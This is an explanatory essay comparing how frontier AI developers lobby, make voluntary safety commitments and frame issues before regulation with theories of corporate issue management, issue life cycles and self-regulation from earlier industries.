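# How AI developers try to shape policy before regulation arrives, compared with earlier industries

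## What does it mean for a company to act before regulation arrives?

Companies usually respond to public concern about their products before a law addresses it. A company that expects new rules can lobby the officials who would write them, promise to behave well without them, or argue that its critics have misdescribed the problem. Anticipatory engagement means doing any of these before binding rules on the matter exist. "Before" refers to a particular rule in a particular place, because a company may already be subject to a statute in one state while it lobbies over a bill in another. General laws on fraud and negligence apply throughout.

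Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have done all of these things. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic exist mainly to build such models. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns his AI venture xAI, build them alongside other businesses.

### Issues, facts and values

Business scholars use "issue" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a gap someone wants to close between what the public expects of companies and what companies do. *Business and Society*, a management textbook by Post, Lawrence and Weber, traces public issues to this gap. Most such gaps never become issues, which is why the definition also requires that someone want the gap closed. In a 1994 passage reproduced on the web page *Expectational Gap*, Wartick and Mahon called such gaps necessary but not sufficient for an issue.

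Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, are a current example. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Companies keep building them, and the residents and candidates who campaign against them turn this gap between what the public wants and what companies do into an issue.

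Mahon, Heugens and McGowan (2016), in *Blending issues and stakeholders*, separate disputes over what is the case, disputes in which the facts clash with someone's idea of what ought to be, and disputes between rival ideas of what ought to be. How much a new data centre will add to local electricity bills is a question of fact that measurement can in principle settle. Measurement can't settle whether a town should accept higher bills for the sake of national economic growth, because that is a question of values. The distinction affects how much weight a company's views carry. A developer tests its own models and so holds much of the evidence on what they can do, which gives lawmakers a reason to consult it on the facts. But it has no comparable expertise in how much risk other people ought to accept.

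The media scholar Graham Knight objects to this vocabulary because calling a problem an "issue" plays down what is wrong with it and makes pollution or exploitation seem like a difference of view, open to negotiation. Dougall reports this objection in an overview of research for the Institute for Public Relations, and also cites two practitioners who say more bluntly that activists deal with problems and companies deal with issues. The criticism has force because an expectation can be reasonable or unreasonable, and the size of the gap between expectation and conduct doesn't show which side should change.

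### Issues management, and why companies want to be early

Large companies employ people to look for such gaps. The practice, called issues management, took shape in the 1960s, when public disaffection with business began to produce new regulation. Igor Ansoff, a scholar of corporate strategy, described its purpose in 1975 as picking up weak signals of a harmful trend before the trend matured. W. Howard Chase, a prominent early advocate, had a broader aim, "meaningful participation in creation of public policy", and compared the work to choosing the theatre of war, the weapons and the timing of the battle.

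Company staff scan news, research and politics for emerging concerns and monitor those that seem likely to grow. They rank each by how likely it is to reach the company and how much damage it could do, then choose a response and check afterwards whether it worked. The company may negotiate privately with officials, run a publicity campaign or change its product, as McDonald's did in 1990 when it moved from plastic to paper packaging in anticipation of pressure. Trade unions, governments and activists use the same methods. Dougall quotes two authors who doubted that any corporate department could bring a public issue to the company's preferred end "with any regularity".

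The argument for acting early is that a company has fewer choices as an issue matures, which Mahon and colleagues call a "receding zone of discretion". At the start, the company can redesign a product, write a code of conduct or work something out with the few groups that care. Later, more people have become involved and taken fixed positions, and in a crisis the company can only react, sometimes to terms set by a government agency. In 2007, for example, Beijing outlawed fitting sunroofs to existing cars. A Chinese sunroof manufacturer that had taken no part in the lobbying that led to the rule then had to scramble to negotiate with other local governments.

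A company benefits from acting while few people are paying attention. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider observed in 1960 that the side that wins over the onlookers wins a public contest. A new issue has hardly any onlookers, and the people it will affect are still working out what is happening to them. Before they form a view, a company that moves quickly can influence how others define the problem and which legislature, agency or court takes it up.

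There are reasons for caution about this picture. Mahon and colleagues support their propositions with illustrations rather than measurements. They also accept that an issue can slip back to an earlier state when the public loses interest or new facts contradict the accepted account, so a company can regain lost room for manoeuvre. Companies that act early have to do so without knowing which issues will matter, since most potential issues come to nothing. Successes may also be partly due to luck. America's beef producers had prepared for mad cow disease for years before the first US case in 2003, and consumer confidence in beef rose afterwards, but inspectors had found only one infected animal, which came from Canada.

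AI lobbying in Washington loosely fits the general pattern. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that early lobbyists used slides and briefing papers to teach members of Congress and their staff how the technology worked. This approach is inexpensive and draws little attention, and it works best on people who have not yet made up their minds. By the autumn of 2026, the industry was spending far more on lobbying, and the public had become far less friendly to it. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports a jump in third-quarter lobbying spending amid bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of greater regulation.

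### Lobbying, promises and framing

Lobbying means direct contact with the officials who make policy. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

Election spending acts a step earlier, by influencing who becomes an official. Its main vehicle is the super PAC, a US political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, including on advertisements for or against a candidate, but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. It can also raise unlimited sums. AI money is spent through two rival networks of super PACs. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Public First was formed months later to oppose it and says it wants tighter regulation. Its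 donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million from the two networks in the 2026 congressional primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over one candidate in New York.

AI developers are only some of the organisations that lobby on AI. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres or self-driving vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on these subjects at least once in 2025, about 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. More than 1,000 clients hired them. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Google had 45. The list of clients with 28 or more lobbyists includes a hospital association, a drug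 makers' association and Walmart, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The count gives anyone who mentioned AI once in a year the same weight as someone who worked on nothing else, so it is a better measure of how widely the subject has spread than of how hard anyone lobbied. The clients also don't all want the same thing. A chipmaker such as Nvidia, an investor such as Andreessen Horowitz and a hospital that buys AI software may each have an interest in a different law. Headline writers often use "the AI industry" for this whole group, but evidence about the group is not evidence about AI developers in particular.

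A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to keep. In AI the most common kind is the safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a framework might commit the company to holding back a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has added safeguards. Companies also make promises jointly. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that provides for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

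Framing is the attempt to settle what an issue is about, and so who should deal with it. Mahon and colleagues cite genetically modified crops, which European opponents define as a matter of public health and Americans as a matter of trade. American carmakers once tried to present road deaths as a question of drivers' qualifications, until the campaigner Ralph Nader made the safety of the car itself the issue. In AI, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A trade group whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google has preferred to talk about an "AI race against China". The first description makes caution look responsible and the second makes delay look dangerous, though a description can be useful to a company and still be accurate.

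### Two meanings of "pre-empt"

Writers on AI policy use the verb "pre-empt" to mean two different things. One is to forestall future regulation, which means preventing or weakening it by acting first. For example, an industry's code of conduct may persuade legislators that they do not need to pass a law. Issues managers have long reasoned this way. One wrote in 1993 that if a company does not respond voluntarily to a public concern, state or federal rules will in most cases eventually force it to.

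The other is federal pre-emption, the legal rule by which US national law displaces state law. Companies can only ask for this. Pre-emption of state AI rules was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), while Congress considered adding it to that year's tax and spending law. The attempt failed, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tries to stop states from regulating AI.

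Federal pre-emption can be a way to forestall regulation, as when a company asks Congress to set aside state rules and put nothing in their place. But a company is not forestalling regulation if it supports a national law that replaces state rules with stricter duties than any of them impose. Whether a call for "one national standard" counts as forestalling therefore depends on what the standard contains.

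### Capture, agenda-setting and safety

What does all this activity achieve? Three readings are in circulation, and the same act can support more than one of them.

Regulatory capture is policy that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of that industry's own actions. To show it, an investigator would need to find a policy, or a decision not to have one, that left the public worse off than a realistic alternative. They would also need evidence that the companies influenced the decision, such as a clause that a bill's sponsor dropped after a developer's lobbyists objected. Spending alone is not enough, and formal tests for capture are stricter still. Tanglis and O'Grady hold that the surge of lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". They do show a surge, and Congress had passed no major AI law when they wrote, but they do not show that it would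 have passed one otherwise. Lawmakers and lobbyists who spoke to ABC News also attributed the lack of legislation to the early briefing campaign. Their accounts are better evidence because some of them were present, though lobbyists have an interest in claiming success.

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider. It isn't necessarily harmful. Companies may have set the agenda if a problem or remedy appears in developers' papers before it appears in hearings and bills, while policymakers ignore other proposals with serious support. The evidence is weaker if academics or campaigners raised the idea before the companies did. Companies' influence can be hard to separate from that of others, as with the extinction statement, which executives and independent experts signed together.

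A company contributes to safety when its action makes harm from AI less likely or less severe than it would otherwise have been. Promising to act does not do this, and keeping the promise may not either. The Accord's signatories have agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anyone will be able to check whether they meet those dates, but the audit would contribute to safety only if the auditor found something the company had missed or ignored and the company changed a model or delayed a release as a result.

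The Accord could end up supporting any of the three readings. Its text refers to possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a tougher regime. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the signatures as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. If legislators come to share Sacks's view, the pact will have made self-regulation the standard remedy, whatever the auditors find, which would be agenda-setting. Calling it capture would also require showing that the companies caused this outcome and that it left the public worse off.

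## What do issue life-cycle models say companies do at each stage?

Issue life-cycle models divide the history of a public concern into stages, from the first complaints to an enforced law or a loss of interest. Business scholars developed most of them to help managers anticipate what would happen next. The best-known model is older than most of the others and focuses more on the public than on companies.

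### How public attention rises and falls

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes five stages in the rise and fall of American public interest in a domestic problem. In the first, pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad, and often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are worried. In the second, a dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarms the public, which also becomes confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them. Much smog, for instance, comes from cars that millions of people want to drive. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or threatened by the subject, and a newer issue takes over. In the fifth, post-problem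 stage, attention stays low for a long time, with occasional revivals.

Downs expected only certain problems to take this course: those that hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and arise from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful few. The problem must also lack, or have lost, the drama that would keep it on television.

Downs's account barely features companies, apart from a mention of the car and highway lobbies, but it implies that if public interest will fade anyway, a company can gain simply by delaying legislation until it does. The danger is that government acts first, because agencies and programmes set up during a surge of interest almost always outlive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985) point out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs left it unclear whether the public realises the costs before government has responded or afterwards,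 when there is already an agency with staff and clients to defend it.

Peters and Hogwood also looked for the cycle in data. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, abolished or replaced an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, which accounted for between 29% (natural resources) and 67% (environment) of its changes. In several areas with data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it.

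This is a rough test. One of the five decades has to come out highest, and defence peaked in the 1940s because of a world war, not because the public had discovered a problem. The before-and-after comparison is more useful for companies. It suggests that if an industry waits for attention to fade, government may remain more involved in its affairs than it was before.

### From unmet expectations to enforced law

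James Post, a management scholar, proposed a sequence that leads to legislation rather than to the public losing interest. Graves, Rehbein and Waddock (2001), in *Fad and Fashion in Shareholder Activism*, summarise it in four stages: a gap opens between what the public expects and what companies do, the gap becomes a political controversy, legislators pass a law, and companies fight over the law in court. John Mahon preferred to call the last stage "coping", since many companies adapt to a law without suing.

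Graves and colleagues note that companies and critics settle some public issues by negotiation, without any law. Activist shareholders, for example, often withdraw a resolution when the company agrees to talk to them. Post and colleagues therefore go too far when they say in their textbook that every public issue passes through these stages, so that managers can predict what will happen if they leave the gap open.

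Post's sequence helps explain why a company's discretion shrinks as an issue develops. Mahon and Waddock (1992), in *Strategic Issues Management*, took up this idea while trying to combine the life-cycle models then in use. They also distinguished symbolic action, which tries to frame an issue, from substantive action, which makes a specific change and often requires money, equipment or staff time. The company can choose between the two until legislators take over. Legislators then decide what counts as an adequate change, and the company bargains over the details. After the law passes, the company can comply, sue or contest enforcement. It usually keeps some discretion even then, because regulators have to interpret the law and may depend on companies for technical information.

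In later work, Mahon and colleagues treat timing as only one of three influences on how an issue develops, along with who becomes involved and what outcome each of them wants. A company that moves early against a determined opponent may therefore have less room to maneuver than one that moves late when nobody cares much.

Simon Zadek, a writer on corporate responsibility, offered another four-stage scheme in a 2004 article for *Harvard Business Review*, "The Path to Corporate Responsibility". It sorts issues by how mature they are:

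- While an issue is latent, activists know about it, but the evidence is weak and most companies ignore or dismiss it.
- When it is emerging, politicians and the media take notice, research accumulates and a few leading companies try out responses.
- When it is consolidating, whole sectors adopt voluntary standards, lawsuits begin and more people come to think that legislation is necessary.
- An institutionalised issue is one that laws or business norms have settled, so that the new practice is an ordinary part of running a company.

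In Zadek's scheme, unlike Post's, an issue can end as a business norm without a law. Zadek also places sector-wide voluntary standards close to legislation, when demand for a law is growing. In Post's scheme, a company that changes its conduct enough to close the gap removes the reason for a law. The existence of a voluntary standard therefore doesn't show whether it is a step towards regulation or a substitute for it.

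### The five phases of the DILC model

The Dialectic Issue LifeCycle (DILC) model considers technology as well as politics. Penna and Geels (2012) developed it in *Multi-dimensional struggles in the greening of industry* and applied it to American carmakers and air pollution. They later used it for car safety and climate change. "Dialectic" refers to the struggle between people who press for a solution and an industry that resists. Penna and Geels expect established companies to resist because they have built their skills, beliefs and sense of purpose around the existing product. In the first three phases, critics mainly threaten a company's public standing. Only in the last two does the problem affect what the company can sell and what it costs to operate, which is when they expect substantive change.

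In phase 1, activists begin to voice a concern whose causes and consequences are still uncertain. Companies face no particular pressure from markets. They either fail to recognise the problem or play it down, and they put no technical effort into solving it.

Phase 2 begins when activists build a movement. Their protests dramatize the problem, the public starts to worry, and policymakers respond with gestures such as a conference or a committee. In *Societal problems and industry reorientation*, Geels and Penna (2015) drew on sociology, political science and management research to describe how companies respond. Companies may deny the problem, say that other matters are more urgent, emphasize doubts about its causes, or dismiss their critics as uninformed or irrational. If denial starts to damage their credibility, they acknowledge the problem. They also form what Geels and Penna call a "closed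 industry front", in which a trade association or similar body speaks for the whole industry. Engineers work on small improvements without changing the basic product, and lobbyists can cite this work as proof that rules are unnecessary. Meanwhile, outsiders such as new entrants may start on more radical alternatives.

In phase 3, rising public attention leads specialised committees and agencies to hold formal hearings and investigations. Companies now argue that regulation is unnecessary because they will act voluntarily, and they may emphasise how costly or technically difficult a solution would be. They publicly describe radical alternatives as unworkable, but may privately explore them in their laboratories in case a law or a competitor forces them to change.

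In phase 4, the most senior politicians get involved and may pass a law that changes the industry's costs. An agency then has to implement it. Companies contest both the law and its implementation while investing more in alternatives. Geels and Penna expect this combination to cause tension within the industry. Companies may stop acting together as some established ones break with the rest or newcomers compete for position. Those ahead in the new technology may even ask for tougher rules, because these would raise their rivals' costs.

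Phase 5 starts only if mainstream customers begin to want the new product, or if taxes, incentives and standards make it profitable. A law alone isn't enough. Companies then reorient towards the new technology and come to see dealing with the problem as part of their industry's purpose.

These expectations yield predictions that a company's conduct could contradict:

| Phase | Pressure on companies | Predicted political response | Predicted technical response | Conduct that would count against the model |
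|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem emerges | Activists raise a concern; causes are uncertain | Denial or neglect | None | Companies publicise the danger themselves |
| 2. Public concern rises | A movement forms; policymakers make gestures | A united industry front against critics | Small improvements to existing products | Leading companies disagree in public about the problem |
| 3. Political debate | Formal hearings and investigations | Promises of voluntary action; warnings about cost | Private research into radical alternatives | Companies make no promises, or ask for binding rules |
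| 4. Substantive policy | Law with real economic effects, then enforcement | Splits; leading firms seek tougher rules on rivals | Heavier investment in alternatives | The industry stays united against the law |
| 5. Markets change | Customers or economic rules reward change | The problem becomes part of the industry's mission | Reorientation to new technology | Companies do only the minimum the law requires |

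Some of these predictions are firmer than others. Geels and Penna say that leading companies "may" argue for tougher rules in phase 4, so an industry that stayed united would weaken the model without refuting it. The model also attributes a motive to companies that their conduct alone cannot confirm. A company that asks for tougher rules might want to burden its rivals or might think the product is dangerous. It helps to know what the proposed rule would cost the company itself, and whether the company still supported the rule when that cost went up.

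In *Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)*, Penna and Geels (2014) revised their earlier assumption that companies' technical responses begin as symbolic and gradually become substantive. A company may build a radical prototype early on to improve its reputation, or to show officials that an option is unworkable. An impressive research programme in phase 2 or 3 is therefore weak evidence that a company has begun to reorient. Sales, investment in production and the withdrawal of older products are stronger evidence.

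They also noticed that the model assumed a single obvious solution. When several technologies compete and expert opinion about which is best keeps changing, a company that commits to one may choose the wrong one. Companies may therefore hedge for longer and make the investment expected in phase 4 late, even if political pressure is strong.

### Issues that stop, skip stages or go back

Few issues move steadily from complaint to law. In *A typology of issue evolution* (1993), Bigelow, Fahey and Mahon describe some other paths, which Penna and Geels adopted. On a halted path, an issue stops because pressure weakens and the industry resists more strongly. On a skipped path, intense outside pressure, perhaps from a crisis, makes the issue skip one or more phases. On a recursive path, the issue moves back and forth as the balance between pressure and resistance changes.

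Counts of shareholder resolutions show how varied the pressure on companies can be. Graves and colleagues sorted 2,944 social policy resolutions, filed with American companies from 1988 to 1998, into 27 categories. Resolutions about business in South Africa rose from 87 in 1988 to 116 in 1990, then fell to five in 1995 and none after that, as apartheid ended. Those on domestic poverty appeared in 1990, doubled to 18 the next year, and were gone by 1993. Human rights resolutions numbered between 18 and 32 a year throughout. Only the South Africa resolutions look much like a completed life cycle. The counts record what activists asked for but give little evidence of how companies responded.

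Companies can help move an issue backwards through the life cycle. Mahon and colleagues describe organisations blurring an issue, splitting it into several smaller ones, or setting groups of critics against each other. But an issue that a company thinks it has dealt with may only have receded, and may return in another form with different opponents.

The DILC's predictions depend on the path an issue takes. If an issue halts in phase 3, companies will have promised voluntary action and no law will have followed. Successful forestalling could produce that result, but so could a public that lost interest for unrelated reasons, or companies that fixed the problem. To tell which happened, an investigator would have to know why legislators stopped. If a crisis makes an issue skip phase 3, a law may arrive before the industry has agreed on any promises. On a recursive path, the model suggests that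 companies will return to defence when pressure falls, perhaps by letting earlier promises lapse. How companies behave after public attention declines is therefore a particularly good test of whether a promise was sincere.

### Why lobbying works less well once voters care

In *Corporate Political Strategies for Widely Salient Issues*, Bonardi and Keim explain why a company's usual methods may fail as an issue grows. They call an issue narrowly salient when only a few organised groups care about it, so officials can settle it among those groups with little public discussion. It becomes widely salient when it interests a large segment of likely voters and their opinions have converged on one or two policies. An issue that worries many people is therefore not widely salient if they support ten different remedies, because no single remedy has much public support.

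Bonardi and Keim describe two processes that lead voters to share a view. In an information cascade, most voters have little reason to study a technical subject, so they copy people who seem better informed. In a reputation cascade, experts and reporters know the subject but care about their standing among colleagues, so some endorse a view they privately doubt if enough others seem to hold it.

In the mathematical model of a reputation cascade, each expert has a threshold, the share of colleagues who must appear to support a view before that expert will support it too. *F*(*x*) is the share of experts whose threshold is at or below *x*. If experts expect *x*% of their colleagues to support the view, *F*(*x*)% will do so. Everyone then revises their estimate, and the process repeats until expected and actual support match, at *F*(*x*) = *x*. In one of Bonardi and Keim's examples, experts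 first expect 10% support, and 32% are willing to speak up at that level. The estimate rises, more experts join in, and support settles at 78%.

With other distributions of thresholds, support can settle at more than one level. In another example, it settles at either 30% or 98%, with a tipping point at 70%. If experts initially expect 50% support, actual support falls to 30%, but if they expect more than 70%, it climbs to 98%. A company that wants to keep an issue small therefore has most influence while experts are still working out what their colleagues think. Bonardi and Keim suggest that it fund research centres and interest groups with a range of views, including some hostile to the company, because visible disagreement keeps experts' estimates of support low.

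Their argument also implies that the denial expected in phases 1 and 2 is often a mistake. A publicity campaign does little to influence experts and can alert the public to a subject they had not heard of. In 1996, the engineering company ABB widely denied that a dam it was to build in Malaysia would harm the environment. The denials raised public awareness but had no effect on the campaigners. This is consistent with the DILC model, which describes what companies tend to do, whether or not it works.

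Once an issue is widely salient, a politician who sides with a company against clear public opinion risks losing re-election. Bonardi and Keim's main example is tobacco. Philip Morris spent $19.6 million on lobbying in Washington in 1996, and three in four members of Congress had accepted money from the industry's political committees over the previous decade, yet new regulations and legal settlements followed. Companies in this position may do better by paying for new research, offering reporters information, or limiting the activity people object to. The drug maker Burroughs Wellcome reduced pressure from AIDS activists by cutting the price of AZT by 20%.

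Bonardi and Keim illustrate their propositions and call on others to test them. Tobacco lobbying failed at a late stage, but the case does not show how much regulation that lobbying had delayed before then. They also give little weight to the simpler explanation that experts come to agree because the evidence has convinced them. In that case, a company that pays for dissent is helping to keep the public misinformed about a real danger, and it may lose its advantage when new results come out.

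### Can anyone tell which stage an issue is in?

Scholars usually date the stages in hindsight. For their study of climate change, Penna and Geels used newspaper articles to measure public attention, the *Congressional Record* and *Federal Register* to measure government activity, and a trade journal and patents to measure the industry's response. They ran a statistical test to find where each series changed most sharply, then used charts and their knowledge of major events to divide 33 years into five periods. The method makes the dating less arbitrary, but it needs data from both sides of a turning point, so a company or legislator in the middle of an issue can't use it to identify the current phase.

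The measures can also move in opposite directions. After 2009, public and congressional attention to climate change fell while federal agency activity and patenting by carmakers rose. Someone judging by newspaper coverage would have placed the issue at an earlier stage than someone judging by agency activity.

Using the DILC also risks circular reasoning, because each phase combines a kind of pressure with a kind of response. Phase 3, for example, has "defensive hedging" in its name. If investigators place an issue in phase 3 because companies are making voluntary promises, they can't then use those promises to confirm the prediction for phase 3. They have to date the pressure separately, from hearings, bills, laws and public opinion, before looking at what companies did. Hoffman (1999) took another approach in *Institutional Evolution and Change*, a study of environmentalism and the US chemical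 industry from 1960 to 1993 that tracked changes in who was taking part in the issue.

The alternative paths also make the models less useful for prediction. An issue can advance, stop, jump ahead or go back, so any sequence of events can be made to fit afterwards. The evidence is also limited, despite the number of models. Graves and colleagues found in 2001 that most work on issue life cycles was conceptual and that the empirical work consisted mainly of case studies. The three DILC studies all concern American carmakers. Penna and Geels chose the United States for the climate study as an extreme case because relations between industry and government there are confrontational and they expected conflict. Their first case, on air pollution, matched phases 1 to 3 but departed from phases 4 and 5.

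The Dutch food industry behaved differently when genetically modified ingredients arrived in the 1990s. In *Strategic Issues Management and Organizational Outcomes*, Heugens (2003) found that companies mainly built relationships with outside groups and developed their own capabilities. He interviewed 23 people involved, searched an industry archive and held three round-table discussions. The industry passed information to the public through the Consumers' League, which had 640,000 members. Unilever appointed advisory directors to its board, and Numico, another food company, set up an independent ethics committee.

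This differs from the denial expected under the model while public concern is growing. But from 1992 to 1995 the companies had joined together in a group called the Informal Consultations on Biotechnology, which looks much like the united front of phase 2. Heugens also surveyed companies and found that those using these methods were more competitive and had a higher standing among their peers, though good management may explain both the methods and the results. The case suggests that the united front may be a more general pattern than denial, which could partly reflect American politics.

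Stage models can be useful even when real cases deviate from them, if researchers can find out why. Penna and Geels present theirs as an ideal type, a simplified pattern to compare real cases with, and they expect deviations. In the air pollution case, they identified several causes of deviation, including weaker public pressure, competing issues, little effect on consumer demand and strong resistance from carmakers. Mahon and colleagues accept that the process may be circular but think knowing the stages still helps people act early.

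The reply works only if the causes are stated in advance. "Issues sometimes go backwards" is compatible with any outcome. A prediction worth testing, because it could turn out to be false, is "If public attention falls before a law passes, companies will stop expanding their voluntary commitments." Used this way, the DILC model is best seen as a set of conditional predictions about how companies respond to particular pressures. It is much less reliable for forecasting when, or whether, a law will arrive.

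Some researchers do not use stages. According to a Kenan Institute summary, Olga Hawn and colleagues explain a company's response by how salient the issue is to the company and by the costs and benefits of acting. Both can be assessed at any time, so this approach avoids the problem of dating stages, but it explains less about how an early response affects the choices available later.

### Policy windows and sudden change

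Political scientists have developed two influential accounts in which law doesn't depend on an issue slowly maturing. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, policy proposals that specialists have been refining, and political events such as elections and changes in the national mood. A major change becomes likely when the three come together in a "policy window", which may open because of a disaster or a new government and usually closes quickly. Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem opens the window.

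This gives companies a different reason to act early. In a life-cycle model, they try to settle an issue before it reaches legislators. On Kingdon's account, they can't know when legislators will act, so they should prepare a proposal and familiarize officials with it. The proposal may exist for years before a crisis leads legislators to adopt it. An investigator can check this by comparing the text of a new statute with proposals that companies or their opponents circulated beforehand.

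Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), use their theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why policy often stays much the same for decades and then changes abruptly. A small group of specialists from agencies, congressional committees and interest groups normally runs each area of policy, and its members share a favourable view of the existing arrangements. Change comes when critics spread a different view of the issue or take it to another venue, such as a court or a different committee. This brings in new participants, each change attracts more, and policy can shift a long way in a short time before settling again.

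A company that benefits from the existing arrangements has the most to fear from a change in who decides, so it may fight harder over whether a state legislature, Congress or a court takes up an issue than over the details of any one bill. Its conduct might also hardly change for years and then change suddenly, instead of moving in order from denial to promises to reorientation.

The DILC model overlaps with both theories because Penna and Geels drew on them. They took the idea of separate problem and solution streams from Kingdon, and the distinction between the specialised committees of phase 3 and the high-level politics of phase 4 from work on punctuated equilibrium. The three accounts differ most over what happens before a law passes. A gradual increase in pressure, matched by a gradual change in what companies offer, would favour the life-cycle model. If an old proposal becomes law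 within weeks of an unrelated disaster, Kingdon's account fits better. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a long quiet period to end when a different set of officials takes control. A shock followed by a law is compatible with all three, since life-cycle theorists can describe it as a skipped path.

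## Why would a company restrain itself before the law requires it?

Life-cycle models predict that companies will offer voluntary restraint while legislators are still debating, but they don't explain why a company would give up profit that the law lets it keep. One answer from economics is that restraint can cost less than the law it prevents. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; final version in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, 2000) models this idea mathematically and tests it on American data about toxic chemicals.

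### A game in three stages

In the model, an industry of identical firms pollutes, and the people who buy its product dislike the pollution. In the first stage, the firms choose how much pollution, if any, to cut voluntarily. In the second, the buyers see this cut and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby, and the result determines how much more the firms must cut. In the third, the firms decide how much to produce and compete for sales, with costs that depend on how much pollution they cut in total.

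Economists solve the game backwards because every player anticipates the later stages. They first work out what the firms would earn at each level of restraint, then what law a political fight would produce, and finally which voluntary offer would leave the firms best off.

It is hard for the public to organise. People have to learn how the pollution affects them, find out which remedies would work and agree on a strategy before they can lobby. Each person gains little by joining in, so many leave the work to others. Firms are fewer and can estimate the cost of a rule more easily, so the model sets their cost of organising, though not of lobbying, at zero. Because a law is hard to obtain, the public will settle for voluntary restraint that is somewhat weaker than the law would be, and that difference makes restraint profitable for firms.

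Voluntary restraint also changes any later fight over regulation. People who already have cleaner air gain less from further pollution cuts, so they lobby less. Firms that have already made the cheap cuts face more expensive ones next, so they lobby harder. The law therefore adds fewer cuts than it would have. Under the model's main assumptions, though, that reduction is smaller than the voluntary cuts, so total cuts still rise.

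### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each unit of strictness is worth 10 to the public and costs the firms 8. A political fight costs the public *F* and the firms 10, and it results in a total strictness of 6 + *v*/2, where *v* is the level the firms have already adopted voluntarily.

The public receives 10*v* if it stays out and 10(6 + *v*/2) − *F* if it fights. It therefore stays out when 10*v* is at least 60 + 5*v* − *F*, which simplifies to *v* ≥ 12 − *F*/5.

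Firms that offer nothing and then fight end up with a strictness of 6, which costs them 48, plus 10 for the fight, for a total of 58. They will pay for deterrence only if it costs less than that. If they expect a fight anyway, they should offer nothing, because each unit they offered would raise the final strictness by half a unit and cost them another 4.

| Cost of a fight to the public (*F*) | Voluntary level that deters a fight | Cost of that level to firms | What firms do | Public's net benefit | Public's net benefit if firms could not self-regulate |
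|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80 | Offer nothing and fight, at a cost of 58 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 7 | 56 | Offer 7 | 70 | 35 |
| 40 | 4 | 32 | Offer 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | Offer nothing, and no fight follows | 0 | 0 |

At *F* = 40, the firms pay 32 instead of 58, and the public ends up with 40 instead of 20. Strictness is 4 rather than the 6 a law would have set, but both sides gain because they avoid a fight that would have cost them 50 in total. At *F* = 25, the firms restrain themselves more than the law would have required. At *F* = 60, they don't need to offer anything, because a fight would cost the public as much as it could win.

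A stronger threat therefore doesn't always produce more restraint. The firms offer more as organising becomes cheaper, until *F* falls below about 24. At that point, deterring a fight costs them more than losing it, so they offer nothing. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that a government that subsidises consumer groups could leave consumers worse off. In the example, the public does better when a fight costs it 25 than when it costs 10. The firms' offer doesn't fall to nothing in every version of the model, because lobbying may cost the public enough to keep deterrence profitable even when organising is free.

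Each firm would like its competitors to pay for the restraint that softens the law. Firms that act separately can therefore deter the public from seeking regulation only when the public's organising costs are fairly high, while firms that coordinate can also do so when those costs are lower. The paper therefore favours letting competitors agree on pollution limits without fear of antitrust prosecution. AI developers have the same reason to make promises jointly, as several did when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026.

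### Why both sides gain, and when they don't

The firms gain from deterrence, since they would not choose it otherwise. The public gains because it could still have fought, and the offer raises what it would get from fighting. In the example at *F* = 40, a fight that starts from a voluntary level of 4 produces a strictness of 8, worth 40 to the public after its costs, while a fight that starts from zero is worth only 20. If the public accepts the offer, the offer must therefore be worth at least 40 to it.

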